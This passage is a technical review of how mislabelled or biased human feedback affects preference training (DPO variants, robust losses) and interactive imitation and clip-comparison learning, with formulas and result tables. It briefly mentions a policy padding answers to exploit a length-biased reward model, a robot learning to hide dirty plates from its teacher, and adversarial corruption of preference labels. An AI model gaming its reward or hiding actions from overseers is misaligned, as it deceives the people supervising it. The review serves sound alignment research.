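In Yuan and colleagues' robot tests, crowd workers' comparisons nearly matched error-free ones, but the researchers had filtered the labels first. Language-model developers often train on comparisons that nobody has checked. *RE-PO* (2026) lists annotator mistakes, inconsistent instructions, uneven expertise and careless or hostile feedback among the sources of wrong labels. The damage depends partly on how many labels are wrong and whether the errors favour one kind of answer.

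### How random flips shrink a preference

Suppose careful raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability $p$, and each label flips with probability $e$ before it reaches the dataset. A recorded vote for A is either a true vote for A that survived or a vote for B that flipped:

$$q=(1-e)\,p+e\,(1-p)=e+(1-2e)\,p$$

With $p=0.8$ and $e=0.2$, the recorded rate $q$ is 0.68, so A still wins, but by a smaller margin. At $e=0.5$, $q$ is one half whatever raters prefer, so the labels carry no information about their preferences. When $e$ is above one half, most labels favor the option that fewer raters prefer.

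When 20% of labels are flipped, the gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula falls from 1.39 to 0.75. If 99% of careful raters prefer A, the gap falls from 4.60 to 1.35, and no recorded gap can exceed 1.39. Because larger gaps shrink more, the recorded preferences no longer fit the formula. For example, if A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, A should beat C by 4. After the flips, the recorded gaps are 0.99, 0.99 and 1.32, and no set of scores fits all three.

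A smaller margin also takes more labels to detect, though enough labels will still recover the correct order. The number needed grows roughly as $1/(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. That is 2.8 times as many labels at a 20% flip rate as with no flips, and 25 times as many at 40%.

### Why a bias towards length can reverse the order

Now suppose A is short, B is long, and careful raters prefer A 70% of the time. Hurried raters mistake length for quality, so they choose B 40% of the time when A is better and always choose B when B is better. A's recorded share is then 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%, which makes B appear to be the preferred answer. Only 28% of the labels are wrong, and the same share of random errors would have left A ahead with 59%.

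Qu, Li and Yuan (2026), in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels*, write the general case with two flip rates, both of which can vary from pair to pair:

$$q=(1-\varepsilon_0)\,p+\varepsilon_1\,(1-p)$$

Here $\varepsilon_0$ is the chance that a true vote for A becomes a vote for B, and $\varepsilon_1$ is the chance of the opposite error. Random flips are the special case where the two rates are equal and the same for every pair.

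More data makes the length bias worse, if anything. With ten labels, A still wins a majority about 20% of the time by luck, but with 10,000 it almost never does. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* that collecting more data is unlikely to fix noise in preferences. Their claim is right for a bias like this one but too pessimistic for random flips, which average out.

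The bias can also go undetected. If raters add the same amount to an answer's score for every extra hundred words, the biased scores fit the Bradley–Terry formula perfectly. A reward model that learns these scores will do well on held-out labels with the same bias, and a policy trained against it can raise its score by padding its answers.

### Direct preference optimization

DPO needs no separate reward model because the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same goal as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, which is to earn a high reward $r$ without moving far from the reference policy. The best policy for that goal has a known form:

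$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

A small $\beta$ lets the reward move the policy further. The factor $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Both answers to a prompt share the same $Z(x)$, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Let $\ell(y)$ stand for the log ratio of the two policies' probabilities, as in the equation above. For a recorded winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the gap and the loss are

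$$u=\beta\,\big(\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)\big),\qquad L=-\log\sigma(u)$$

Training raises the probability of the answer labeled better relative to the one labeled worse. No one judges the new policy's answers unless developers repeat the whole process with new comparisons.

Qu and colleagues show that the loss on a pair is lowest when $u=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so flipped labels directly change the learned policy. Suppose the reference policy gives A and B equal probability and $\beta$ is 0.5. A clean preference of 80% makes A 16 times as likely as B, while the recorded 68% makes it 4.5 times as likely. Lowering $\beta$ to about 0.27 would restore the factor of 16. But flips shrink large gaps by a greater proportion than small ones, so the same $\beta$ would overcorrect weaker preferences and undercorrect stronger ones.

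Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, tested a lower $\beta$ on a model trained to write positive film reviews. With 40% of the labels flipped, the model still performed worse than one trained on clean labels. Lowering $\beta$ did help when the reference model had been fine-tuned on poor text, because the policy then had to move further from its starting point.

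Flipped labels have an outsized effect on DPO because it gives more weight to comparisons where the policy disagrees with the label, which is useful only when the labels are right. The weight is $\sigma(-u)$, where $u$ is the margin by which the policy favours the response labelled as better. If the policy rightly favours A by 3, a correct label has weight 0.05, while a flipped label has weight 0.95 and pushes the policy in the wrong direction.

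### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, change the loss so that the flips cancel on average. Let $L_+$ be the DPO loss with the label as recorded and $L_-$ the loss with the label reversed. The goal is a combination $aL_++bL_-$ whose average over flips equals the loss on the true label. A true label survives with probability $1-e$ and flips with probability $e$, so the weights must satisfy

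$$(1-e)\,a+e\,b=1,\qquad e\,a+(1-e)\,b=0$$

The first equation keeps the full loss on the true label, and the second removes any loss on its reverse. Solving them gives the robust DPO loss:

$$\hat L=\frac{(1-e)\,L_+-e\,L_-}{1-2e}$$

At a 20% flip rate this is $\tfrac43L_+-\tfrac13L_-$. A flipped label still moves the model in the wrong direction, and more strongly than before, but the correct labels now have a large enough effect to make up for it.

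The formula requires the flip rate, and a wrong guess distorts the result. For an assumed rate $e'$, the loss is lowest when the policy's preference is $(q-e')/(1-2e')$. Suppose the true preference is 80% and 20% of labels are flipped, so the recorded rate $q$ is 68%. Assuming 20% flips recovers the true 80%, while assuming 10% gives 73% and assuming 30% gives 95%. Assuming 35% gives 110%, which no policy can reach, so training would widen the gap without limit. The flip rate cannot be determined from the recorded votes alone, because a true preference of 68% with no flips would also give a recorded rate of 68%.

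Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their theory and tune it by cross-validation in practice. Held-out labels that contain errors still work for this if the errors are random. If 20% of labels are flipped, a policy that orders 90% of pairs correctly would agree with 74% of the labels, and one that orders 80% correctly would agree with 68%, so the better policy still scores higher. If the errors instead favor longer answers, cross-validation might pick the policy that prefers long answers.

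They prove that, for a simple class of policies and data that cover the relevant features well, flipped labels multiply the error bound by $1/(1-2e)$ and the amount of data required by $1/(1-2e)^2$. The correction removes the bias that flipped labels cause, but it cannot recover the information lost to them.

### Repairs that soften, cap or reweight

An older method, conservative DPO (cDPO), also needs a flip rate. It trains on *soft labels*, so with a flip rate of 20% it treats each recorded winner as 80% likely to be the better answer. Its loss is $(1-e)L_++eL_-$, with a plus sign where robust DPO has a minus. This stops the policy from becoming too sure of any one label, but it applies the flips a second time. If an answer is truly preferred 80% of the time, the flips lower the recorded rate to 68%, and cDPO lowers the training target further, to 61%.

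R3M works without a known flip rate. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) give every comparison its own correction $\delta_i$ and replace $\sigma(u_i)$ with $\sigma(u_i+\delta_i)$. A penalty $\lambda|\delta_i|$ keeps most corrections at zero. When a label strongly contradicts the others, a nonzero correction gives a lower total loss than changing the policy to fit the label. The best correction is $\max\{\log(1/\lambda-1)-u_i,\,0\}$, which limits the size of the gradient of each label's loss with respect to $u_i$ to at most $\lambda$.

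Dr. DPO, the method of Wu and colleagues, uses the loss

$$-\beta'\log\Big(\text{average of }\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}\Big)$$

Dr. DPO's loss multiplies each comparison's gradient by $\sigma(u)^{1/\beta'}$, relative to the average, so labels that the policy finds unlikely count for less. Lowering $\beta'$ strengthens this effect. The name refers to distributionally robust optimization, which normally raises the weight of badly fitted examples to guard against the worst case, whereas Dr. DPO lowers it.

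The table compares these losses on an example in which every careful rater prefers A, the policy already favours A by a gap of 3, and 20% of the labels are flipped. A negative net pull shrinks the gap until the pulls from correct and flipped labels balance, which happens at a gap of 1.39 for plain DPO.

| Loss | Pull of a correct label towards A | Pull of a flipped label towards B | Net pull towards A |
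|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no flips | 0.05 | – | +0.05 |
| DPO | 0.05 | 0.95 | −0.15 |
| cDPO, $e=0.2$ | −0.15 | 0.75 | −0.27 |
| Robust DPO, $e=0.2$ | 0.38 | 1.29 | +0.05 |
| R3M, $\lambda=0.3$ | 0.05 | 0.30 | −0.02 |
| Dr. DPO, $\beta'=1$ | 0.06 | 0.06 | +0.04 |

Given the correct flip rate, Robust DPO's expected gradient exactly matches the gradient from clean labels. R3M and Dr. DPO come close without knowing the flip rate because they reduce the influence of labels that contradict the policy. This does harm when the policy is wrong. For example, if the policy already overrates long answers, these methods treat correct labels favoring short answers as errors.

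### Filtering and reversing labels

Qu and colleagues describe ROPO, which gives uncertain comparisons less weight and alternates training with the removal of suspected errors. Deleting a flipped comparison wastes it, since a learner that could detect the flip could reverse the label instead.

Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, try to do that. For each comparison, their method computes the gap $u$, subtracts a running average of recent gaps and divides by their standard deviation. A high result is evidence that the label is correct, a low result is evidence that it is flipped, and a result near zero is evidence that the answers are about equally good. The method turns this evidence into three weights, which mix the ordinary DPO loss, the loss for the reversed label and a loss that discourages any large gap. Training begins with plain DPO because the policy initially equals its reference,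 which makes the gap zero on every pair. Later, the method corrects a label only to the extent that one of the three weights dominates.

The reversal improved results in an ablation on a small model. When Cho and colleagues removed the flipped state, the average win rate against plain DPO fell from 59.0% to 51.6%. Reducing the weight of uncertain comparisons without reversing them gave 53.4%.

However, the method compares each gap with the average gap rather than with zero. If gaps average 3 with a standard deviation of 1, a comparison with a gap of 1 looks flipped even though the policy agrees with its label. This may be why the flipped state received 27% of the weight when Cho and colleagues flipped only 5% of the labels, and 47% when they flipped 30%, although some of the original labels were probably wrong too. The weights still carry information, since with 20% of labels flipped, a flipped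 comparison got a higher flip weight than an unflipped one about 73% of the time.

Qu and colleagues instead train a small network to weight the comparisons. They reword prompts by translating them into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the policy's preferences stay the same after the rewording. This needs no trusted labels, but a policy that always prefers the longer answer would also keep the same preferences.

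### Measured damage by flip rate

Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 models to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true score. They flipped the labels on 40% of 10,000 comparisons. After training, plain DPO scored 0.88 and robust DPO 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels. The soft labels of cDPO lowered the score to 0.83. When the researchers instead trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, soft labels raised the score from 0.78 to 0.87, and the debiased loss raised it to 0.94. The researchers had removed all close comparisons, which made the test a favourable one.

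Cho and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 80 general prompts. The table gives each method's win rate, in percent, against plain DPO trained without added flips.

| Method | 5% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| RE-PO | 46.9 | 48.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

With so few prompts, differences of several points are weak evidence, and PLC-DPO probably did not improve when the flip rate rose from 10% to 20%. The decline of Dr. DPO and RE-PO at 30% is too large to attribute to the small number of prompts. Cho and colleagues also tested a baseline named rDPO, which did badly, but they cite a different 2024 method when describing the experiment, so its scores may not reflect Chowdhury and colleagues' loss.

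Qu and colleagues used a larger model, 800 prompts per task and GPT-5.1 as the judge. They compared each method with plain DPO trained on the same flipped labels. A score of 1 means equal performance, and 2 means the method won every comparison.

| Method | Summaries, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% | Dialogue, 20% flipped | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
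| Robust DPO | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.22 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.44 | 1.52 | 1.37 | 1.40 | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| Learned weights | 1.48 | 1.53 | 1.50 | 1.45 | 1.61 | 1.24 |

Soft labels again did worse than no correction. Dr. DPO clearly beats DPO when both train on flipped labels, which is compatible with its falling behind clean-label DPO in the smaller study. On dialogue with 40% flips, the learned weights barely differed between unflipped and flipped comparisons, averaging 0.52 and 0.50 respectively.

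### When plain training survives the flips

Plain preference training can sometimes absorb a great many flips. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, studied the chance that a trained policy puts a new pair in the wrong order. In their model, prompts fall into two clusters that call for opposite answers, and training stops after a limited number of steps. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the chance of error stays close to zero as long as

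$$e\le\frac12-O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of comparisons and $\gamma$ measures how tight the clusters are. With more data, the tolerable flip rate approaches one half. For looser clusters, the data requirement grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2e)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The flips cancel within each cluster because all its prompts move the policy in the same direction.

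Im and Li checked the pattern by training Llama models to agree or disagree with statements expressing particular dispositions. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for a disposition whose positive and negative statements were far apart in the model's representations than for one whose statements were close together. An instruction-tuned model separated the statements better than a smaller base model and was also more robust. Results were similar for three losses, including DPO's.

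The result covers only whether the policy orders each pair correctly. It does not measure how much the margins shrink, which limits how far a policy improves. Im and Li also expect the result to extend to flip rates that vary between comparisons, with the average rate in place of $e$, but this cannot hold in general. If raters flip 60% of the labels in one cluster and none in the other, the average is 30%, but the policy learns the first cluster's preferences backwards.

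### Guarantees against an adversary

An adversary can choose which labels to change, so averaging gives no protection. Suppose 55 of 100 raters prefer A and the adversary reverses ten of those votes. This leaves 45 votes for A, the same result as if 55 raters had preferred B and no votes had been changed. No algorithm can distinguish these cases using only the votes, and collecting more labels does not help if the same share is corrupted.

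Bukharin and colleagues allow labels to be corrupted in any way but limit how many are corrupt. If $s$ of $n$ labels are corrupt, their bound on the squared error of the learned reward contains a term proportional to $s/n$. This term approaches zero as the dataset grows if the number of corrupt labels grows more slowly, for example from 100 in 10,000 to 1,000 in a million. If 10% of the labels are corrupt at every dataset size, the term stays constant.

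*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) considers an adversary who corrupts a fixed fraction of comparisons by flipping the label or altering the recorded behaviour. The method finds a set of reward functions that could plausibly have produced the data, then chooses a policy that does well under the least favourable of them. This applies pessimism to the reward, and the guarantees again depend on how well the data cover good behaviour.

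Flipping labels at random with a known probability before anyone sees them protects raters' privacy, but it can make an attack more damaging. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, prove for linear models that corruption after this step is harder to handle than corruption before it. This may be because the learner corrects for a flip probability of $e$ by dividing by $1-2e$. When $e=0.25$, the learner divides by 0.5, which doubles the influence of every label the adversary changed after the privacy flips.

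### What protection costs when labels are clean

A method designed to allow for wrong labels can perform worse when the labels are right. Kim and colleagues' DPO-PRO adjusts the share of votes each answer received, $q$, by up to $\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}$, away from the answer the policy currently ranks higher. With $\rho=0.1$, if 68% of votes favour A and the policy also ranks A higher, the training target for A falls to 53%. A share of 95% falls only to 88%, and a single unrepeated label does not move at all, because its one vote counts as unanimous.

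They tested this on a public health task in which a language model writes reward functions for allocating health workers' phone calls to mothers. GPT-4o mini judged the outcomes against those of reward functions from the training data. Without added noise, plain DPO won 55.0% of comparisons, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of the preference labels flipped, the order reversed, with plain DPO winning 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%.

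DPO-PRO's caution could explain the first result, but not why it gained 29 points when its labels got worse. Variation between runs or in the judge's verdicts may explain much of both gaps. On UltraFeedback, a general set of comparisons, DPO-PRO's disadvantage was smaller. Without added noise, GPT-4o mini picked plain DPO's answers over the dataset's chosen ones 43.8% of the time, and DPO-PRO's between 40.3% and 43.2% of the time, with the most cautious setting lowest. A reward model scored DPO-PRO above plain DPO at its two milder settings.

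DPO-PRO's clearest advantage on that dataset came at a flip rate of 60%, where most labels are wrong. A method that learns less from its labels should do better there, so this result shows little about DPO-PRO's value at ordinary error rates. At a flip rate of 30%, Dr. DPO beat it on every measure.

Protecting against wrong labels does not necessarily hurt performance when no noise is added. When Cho and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback without flipping any labels, PLC-DPO and ROPO beat plain DPO in about 60% of comparisons on average, while the other robust methods stayed near 50% or below. The existing labels may have contained enough errors for correction to help.

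### How far injected flips resemble human error

Random flips affect obvious and close comparisons equally often. People reverse themselves more on close calls, where a wrong label does little harm, so random flips are in that respect harsher than ordinary human error. Bukharin and colleagues tested an extreme case on simulated robots by reversing only the clearest comparisons. With about 6% of labels reversed, a four-legged robot's return was 88% of what it achieved with the true reward. With 25% reversed, its return fell to 21%, and R3M raised that only to 26%.

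In another respect, injected flips are too mild a test, because they don't favour any particular kind of answer. None of these language-model experiments adds a length bias or a preference for confident wording. Robust DPO's correction assumes one flip rate for all comparisons, and the methods that rely on the policy can treat a widely shared bias as correct. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their method may fail when the policy and its reference model share systematic errors.

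Injected flips come on top of errors already in the data, and estimates of those errors vary widely. Im and Li cite studies that put the noise in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless dialogues at 25% to 30%. R3M marked 1.2% of the comparisons in the same collection as outliers, and 10.8% of those in a set of summaries, though these figures depend partly on its penalty setting. If 25% of the dialogue labels were already wrong at random, flipping 40% of all the labels would bring the share of wrong labels to 45%, leaving correct labels ahead by only 10 percentage points. That could explain why the learned weights in Qu and colleagues' dialogue test stopped working.

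Tests on unaltered human labels avoid this problem. On the same two datasets, R3M raised DPO's win rate over the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% for dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% for summaries. However, Claude 3 judged the answers, and if the judge shares the raters' bias towards longer answers, such a test can reward a policy for learning that bias.

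## Imperfect human teachers during an agent's training

A teacher who watches an agent learn can respond to its current mistakes, including ones no demonstrator made, which isn't possible with a fixed set of comparisons. But the teacher has to judge unfamiliar situations, often quickly, and an error in one round can change what the agent does in the next.

### Labelling the situations the learner reaches

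DAgger (dataset aggregation), which Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011, is the standard remedy for compounding error. The algorithm first trains a policy to imitate the teacher's demonstrations. That policy then performs the task, and the teacher labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The algorithm adds these labels to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. If the household robot's arm drifts two centimetres to the left, the next dataset includes the action the teacher would take from there.

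With enough rounds, the best of the resulting policies, $\hat\pi$, has a total cost of at most

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon+O(1)$$

Here $T$ is the number of steps and $J(\pi^*)$ is the teacher's cost. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is how often the best available policy would disagree with the teacher's labels in the situations reached during training. The factor $u$ is the most that one wrong action could add to the cost if the teacher took over immediately afterwards. In a 100-step task with $\varepsilon=1\%$ and $u=2$, the middle term is 2, while plain cloning's $T^2\varepsilon$ term is 100.

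An imperfect teacher can make every part of this bound worse. The learner inherits the teacher's cost, so it puts the glasses on the wrong rack if the teacher does. $u$ is large if the teacher recovers badly from the learner's mistakes, and $\varepsilon$ is large if the teacher's labels are inconsistent.

DAgger worked with a human teacher on a kart-racing game. More laps of ordinary demonstrations did not improve the cloned policy, because the laps were nearly identical and never showed how to recover from mistakes. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after five rounds of one lap each, and never fell off after 15 rounds.

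### Why people label badly

In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster. Each person used both ordinary demonstrations and DAgger-style labelling. With 60 runs of training data, the robots succeeded 60% of the time after demonstrations and 40% after labelling.

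The participants struggled to label recordings of the robot because they had to imagine the effect of each movement, whereas someone steering it sees the effect and adjusts. Many of the situations also arose from the robot's earlier errors and needed more complicated manoeuvres than a normal run.

Random mistakes would probably have done less damage. When Laskey and colleagues replaced 30% of the labels with random actions in simulated grid worlds, DAgger and behaviour cloning both needed more data but still matched the teacher's performance. In the simulations, DAgger clearly beat cloning when the policy was a simple linear model, but the two did equally well when the policy was flexible enough to represent the teacher's behaviour.

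### Correcting each teacher's habits

Labelling errors are easier to correct if each person makes them consistently. Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues tested this in *MIND MELD*. Participants watched a simulated car drive itself and turned a steering wheel to show how it should have steered. Some turned too far or not far enough, and some reacted late.

Each teacher first labelled the same set of recorded drives, for which a path planner and a controller supplied the ideal steering. A network used these drives to learn a short list of numbers describing each teacher's style. The network uses those numbers and the labels just before and after a given moment to predict how far that moment's label is from the ideal. The later labels matter because a slow reaction appears only after the moment it was meant for. DAgger then trains on the corrected labels.

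The network was trained on data from 76 people. Another 42 people labelled the recorded drives and then each taught three cars, one by cloning, one by DAgger and one by MIND MELD, in random order. The correction improved the new participants' labels on the recorded drives by 37.6%. The MIND MELD car reached its goal 2.1 times as often as the DAgger car and 2.6 times as often as the car trained by cloning. Its advantage over DAgger tended to be larger for people who reacted later.

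Uncorrected DAgger also did somewhat better than cloning in this study, finishing an average of 24.8 units from the goal, compared with 28.2 for cloning. The result of Laskey and colleagues therefore does not hold for all human labels.

MIND MELD needs practice tasks with known right answers, and it assumes that a person's habits carry over from those tasks to the real one. The test drive closely resembled the practice drives, and steering involves only one number. The experiment did not include a car trained with the same correction for every teacher, so it does not show how much personalizing the correction contributed. Correcting for late steering would not help if the teacher had misunderstood the goal.

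### Learning from when a teacher steps in

People can often recognise a mistake without being able to correct it well. HG-DAgger, a common variant of DAgger, lets the teacher take over when something goes wrong and then trains the agent to imitate the teacher's actions. If a safety driver brakes hard just before a collision, the car learns to brake hard, when it should have learned to avoid the situation.

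Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) use the timing of the takeover instead. Their method, *RLIF*, gives a reward of −1 to the action just before each takeover and 0 to every other action. A reinforcement learning algorithm searches for behaviour that leads to fewer takeovers. The teacher's own actions remain in the data, but the algorithm does not assume they are right. The training of $\pi^*_{0.6}$, by contrast, marks every human correction as good.

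Luo and colleagues tested this with simulated teachers that used one policy to act and a separate value estimate to decide when to step in. When the teacher's action had a clearly higher estimated value than the agent's, the probability that the teacher stepped in was usually about 95%. Otherwise it was about 5%. The table gives scores on a scale where 100 is the score of a reference expert. In the "random" column, the timing of takeovers carried no information.

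| Task | Teacher's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | DAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot hand turning a pen | 90 | 88.5 | 42.9 | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Robot hand turning a pen | 10 | 64.0 | 28.3 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
| Two-legged walker | 110 | 109.0 | 106.5 | 53.6 | 57.9 |
| Two-legged walker | 20 | 102.9 | 19.1 | 11.9 | 12.4 |
| Hopping robot | 110 | 109.2 | 93.8 | 80.3 | 70.6 |
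| Hopping robot | 15 | 108.0 | 75.1 | 25.2 | 19.5 |

A teacher who could barely make the robot walk still trained it to an expert standard, because their judgement was much better than their control. When Luo and colleagues made the value estimate behind a teacher's judgement less accurate, the trained policies got worse. Their theory also depends on the quality of that judgement. DAgger's bound includes the gap between the best policy and the teacher's own behaviour, while RLIF's bound uses the smaller of that gap and the gap between the best policy and the policy behind the teacher's judgement.

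The method also worked with a person supervising a real robot arm. The arm learned to insert a peg with a tolerance of 1.5 mm, succeeding every time after six rounds and 20 minutes, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success after seven rounds. The teacher was an experienced user, so these results do not show how well the method would work with an inattentive or confused one.

RLIF also treats every step without a takeover as equally good. If the robot hides dirty plates where the teacher cannot see them, the teacher does not take over, and training can reinforce the hiding.

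### Comparing clips during training

Teachers can also compare short clips of the agent's behaviour. PEBBLE, the algorithm that most of the following experiments build on, works in a loop:

1. The agent explores without feedback, earning a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips are varied.
2. The algorithm picks pairs of clips from the agent's stored behaviour, and the teacher chooses the better clip in each pair.
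3. A reward model learns from all the comparisons so far.
4. The algorithm recalculates the rewards for all the stored behaviour, and the policy trains on them. New behaviour then supplies clips for the next round of comparisons.

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) created flawed simulated teachers for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for agents that learn from a teacher's choices between pairs of clips. One teacher gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses according to the Bradley–Terry formula, so it errs mostly on close calls. A short-sighted teacher gives each step 10% less weight than the next, so the first step of a 50-step clip gets less than 1% of the last step's weight. A fourth skips pairs in which both clips are poor, and a fifth declares a tie when the clips are about equally good.

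PEBBLE learned fairly well from teachers who skipped pairs or declared ties. On a four-legged walking task, it learned even better from their feedback than from a perfect choice on every pair. It often performed poorly when teachers gave wrong answers. Softening the labels barely helped, as in the language-model experiments.

Lee and colleagues also compared ways of choosing clips. On the four-legged task, asking about pairs on which the reward model was uncertain worked best. This method gets the most from a perfect teacher, but a person may find the same pairs hard to judge and may give more wrong answers.

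### When the first reward model is wrong

An early mistake in the reward model affects which comparisons come next. Suppose the robot can carry plates one at a time or drag them across the counter. The teacher prefers carrying, but 30% of the teacher's answers are wrong. After five comparisons of the two methods, there is a 16% chance that most answers favour dragging. After fifty, the chance is well below 1%. But if the policy switches to dragging after the first five, nearly all the new clips may show dragging, leaving the teacher few chances to say that carrying is better.

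*RIME* (2024), by Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, addresses a related problem at the start of training. PEBBLE keeps the policy from the exploration stage but discards the value network. A new value network learns from a reward model trained on a few unreliable comparisons, and the network's bad estimates can erase what the policy has learned. RIME first trains the reward model to reproduce the exploration rewards, so the policy, value network and reward model can all carry over. This *warm start* reduced the drop in performance when comparisons began.

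RIME also filters the comparisons. If the reward model gives a recorded choice probability $p$, the choice has a loss of $-\ln p$. RIME keeps it if

$$-\ln p < -\ln m+\frac{m}{2}+\beta_t s$$

where $m$ is the largest loss among the choices it trusted in the previous update and $s$ is the standard deviation of the losses. The factor $\beta_t$ falls from 3 to 1 during training, which makes the filter stricter. With $m=0.2$ and no extra tolerance, RIME would keep choices to which the model gives a probability above 18%. It reverses a label if the model gives it a probability below 0.1%, and ignores those in between.

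The table shows results with a simulated teacher who makes random mistakes. The first two rows give returns and the last two give success rates in percent. For the final two columns, the teacher gave four times as many comparisons on the hammer task and twice as many on the others.

| Task | RIME, 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | RIME, 30% wrong, more comparisons | PEBBLE, 30% wrong, more comparisons |
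|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walking | 909 | 806 | 493 | 741 | 431 |
| Four-legged walking | 484 | 400 | 117 | 301 | 125 |
| Pressing a button | 99.9 | 92.2 | 38.8 | 80.0 | 22.0 |
| Using a hammer | 46.5 | 41.2 | 1.8 | 58.5 | 8.6 |

On two-legged walking with 30% errors, the warm start alone raised PEBBLE's return from 431 to 483, the filter alone to 457, and the two together to 741. The filter depends on the reward model's predictions, so it helps little until the model is reasonably good. But on a running task, RIME's average over all error rates was almost the same as PEBBLE's. The hammer task used 80,000 comparisons at the highest error rate, which would take a person more than 200 hours at ten seconds each.

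Cheng, Xiong and colleagues also recruited five students with no knowledge of robotics to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' choices contradicted an expert's hand-written reward. RIME still learned consecutive backflips from 100 comparisons and far outperformed PEBBLE. If the errors had been random, the 100 comparisons would have carried about as much information as four correct ones. It is more likely that the students disagreed with the reward mainly when the clips were similar, or that they judged backflips by a somewhat different standard.

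*From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) found even higher disagreement in the pen task, where human choices contradicted the task's reward 60% of the time in one fixed dataset and 55% in another. Random guessing would contradict the reward about 50% of the time, so the raters may have been judging something that the reward does not measure.

### Errors that pass the filter

RIME's filter handles random mistakes well because many of them contradict a confident prediction. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) tested errors that depend on the clips. The table gives RIME's average return over five runs with 30% of the labels wrong.

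| Which comparisons are wrong | Two-legged walking | Running | Four-legged walking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ones | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| Those with similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| Those on which the reward model is least certain | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| Those that score highest on both counts | 369 | 295 | 156 |

When the reward model is uncertain, it gives each answer a probability of about 50%, so a wrong answer has a loss of only about 0.69 and easily passes the filter. These errors can also involve very different clips if the model has not yet learned which is better. On two-legged walking, however, errors that depended on the clips did no more harm than random ones, though results varied considerably between runs.

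Li, Kethireddy and Das also compared RIME with PEBBLE and two other methods that have no filter. RIME came first in 6% of the tests on the running task, 37% on two-legged walking and 44% on four-legged walking. If the four methods were equally good, each would come first 25% of the time, so the comparison counts against RIME only on the running task.

In another experiment, the teacher was a vision-language model, which can interpret images. In a game that involves balancing a pole, a small model gave wrong answers 45.8% of the time, mostly on similar images. The agent still reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random, so the same error rate can do very different amounts of damage. With a larger model that made almost no errors, the agent reached −46. On a harder task, in which a robot arm had to put a ball into a goal, none of the models taught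 the agent successfully.

### Checking feedback against results

RIME uses one learned model to judge whether the teacher is right, so it has no independent way to detect a mistake that the model and the teacher share. In *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback*, Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz check the teacher's feedback against the task's true reward. Their method, REPaIR, is for tasks where a correct reward exists but arrives too rarely to guide learning well. In one test, an agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another, and a simulated teacher praised or criticised each action.

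For each action in each situation, REPaIR records the highest total reward of any episode that included it. If that total is among the best seen, the algorithm keeps the teacher's praise for the action and turns criticism into praise. If the total is among the worst, it keeps criticism and turns praise into criticism. It ignores the teacher's comment if the total is in between.

The tests used six levels of teacher accuracy, with correct feedback in between 0% and 100% of situations. REPaIR matched or improved the expected performance of two existing methods at five of the levels, and of a third at all six. It can correct even consistently wrong feedback, but only because it already has a reliable measure of success. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues note that without such extra information, the agent cannot tell what behaviour the teacher really wants.

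### Teachers who improve with practice

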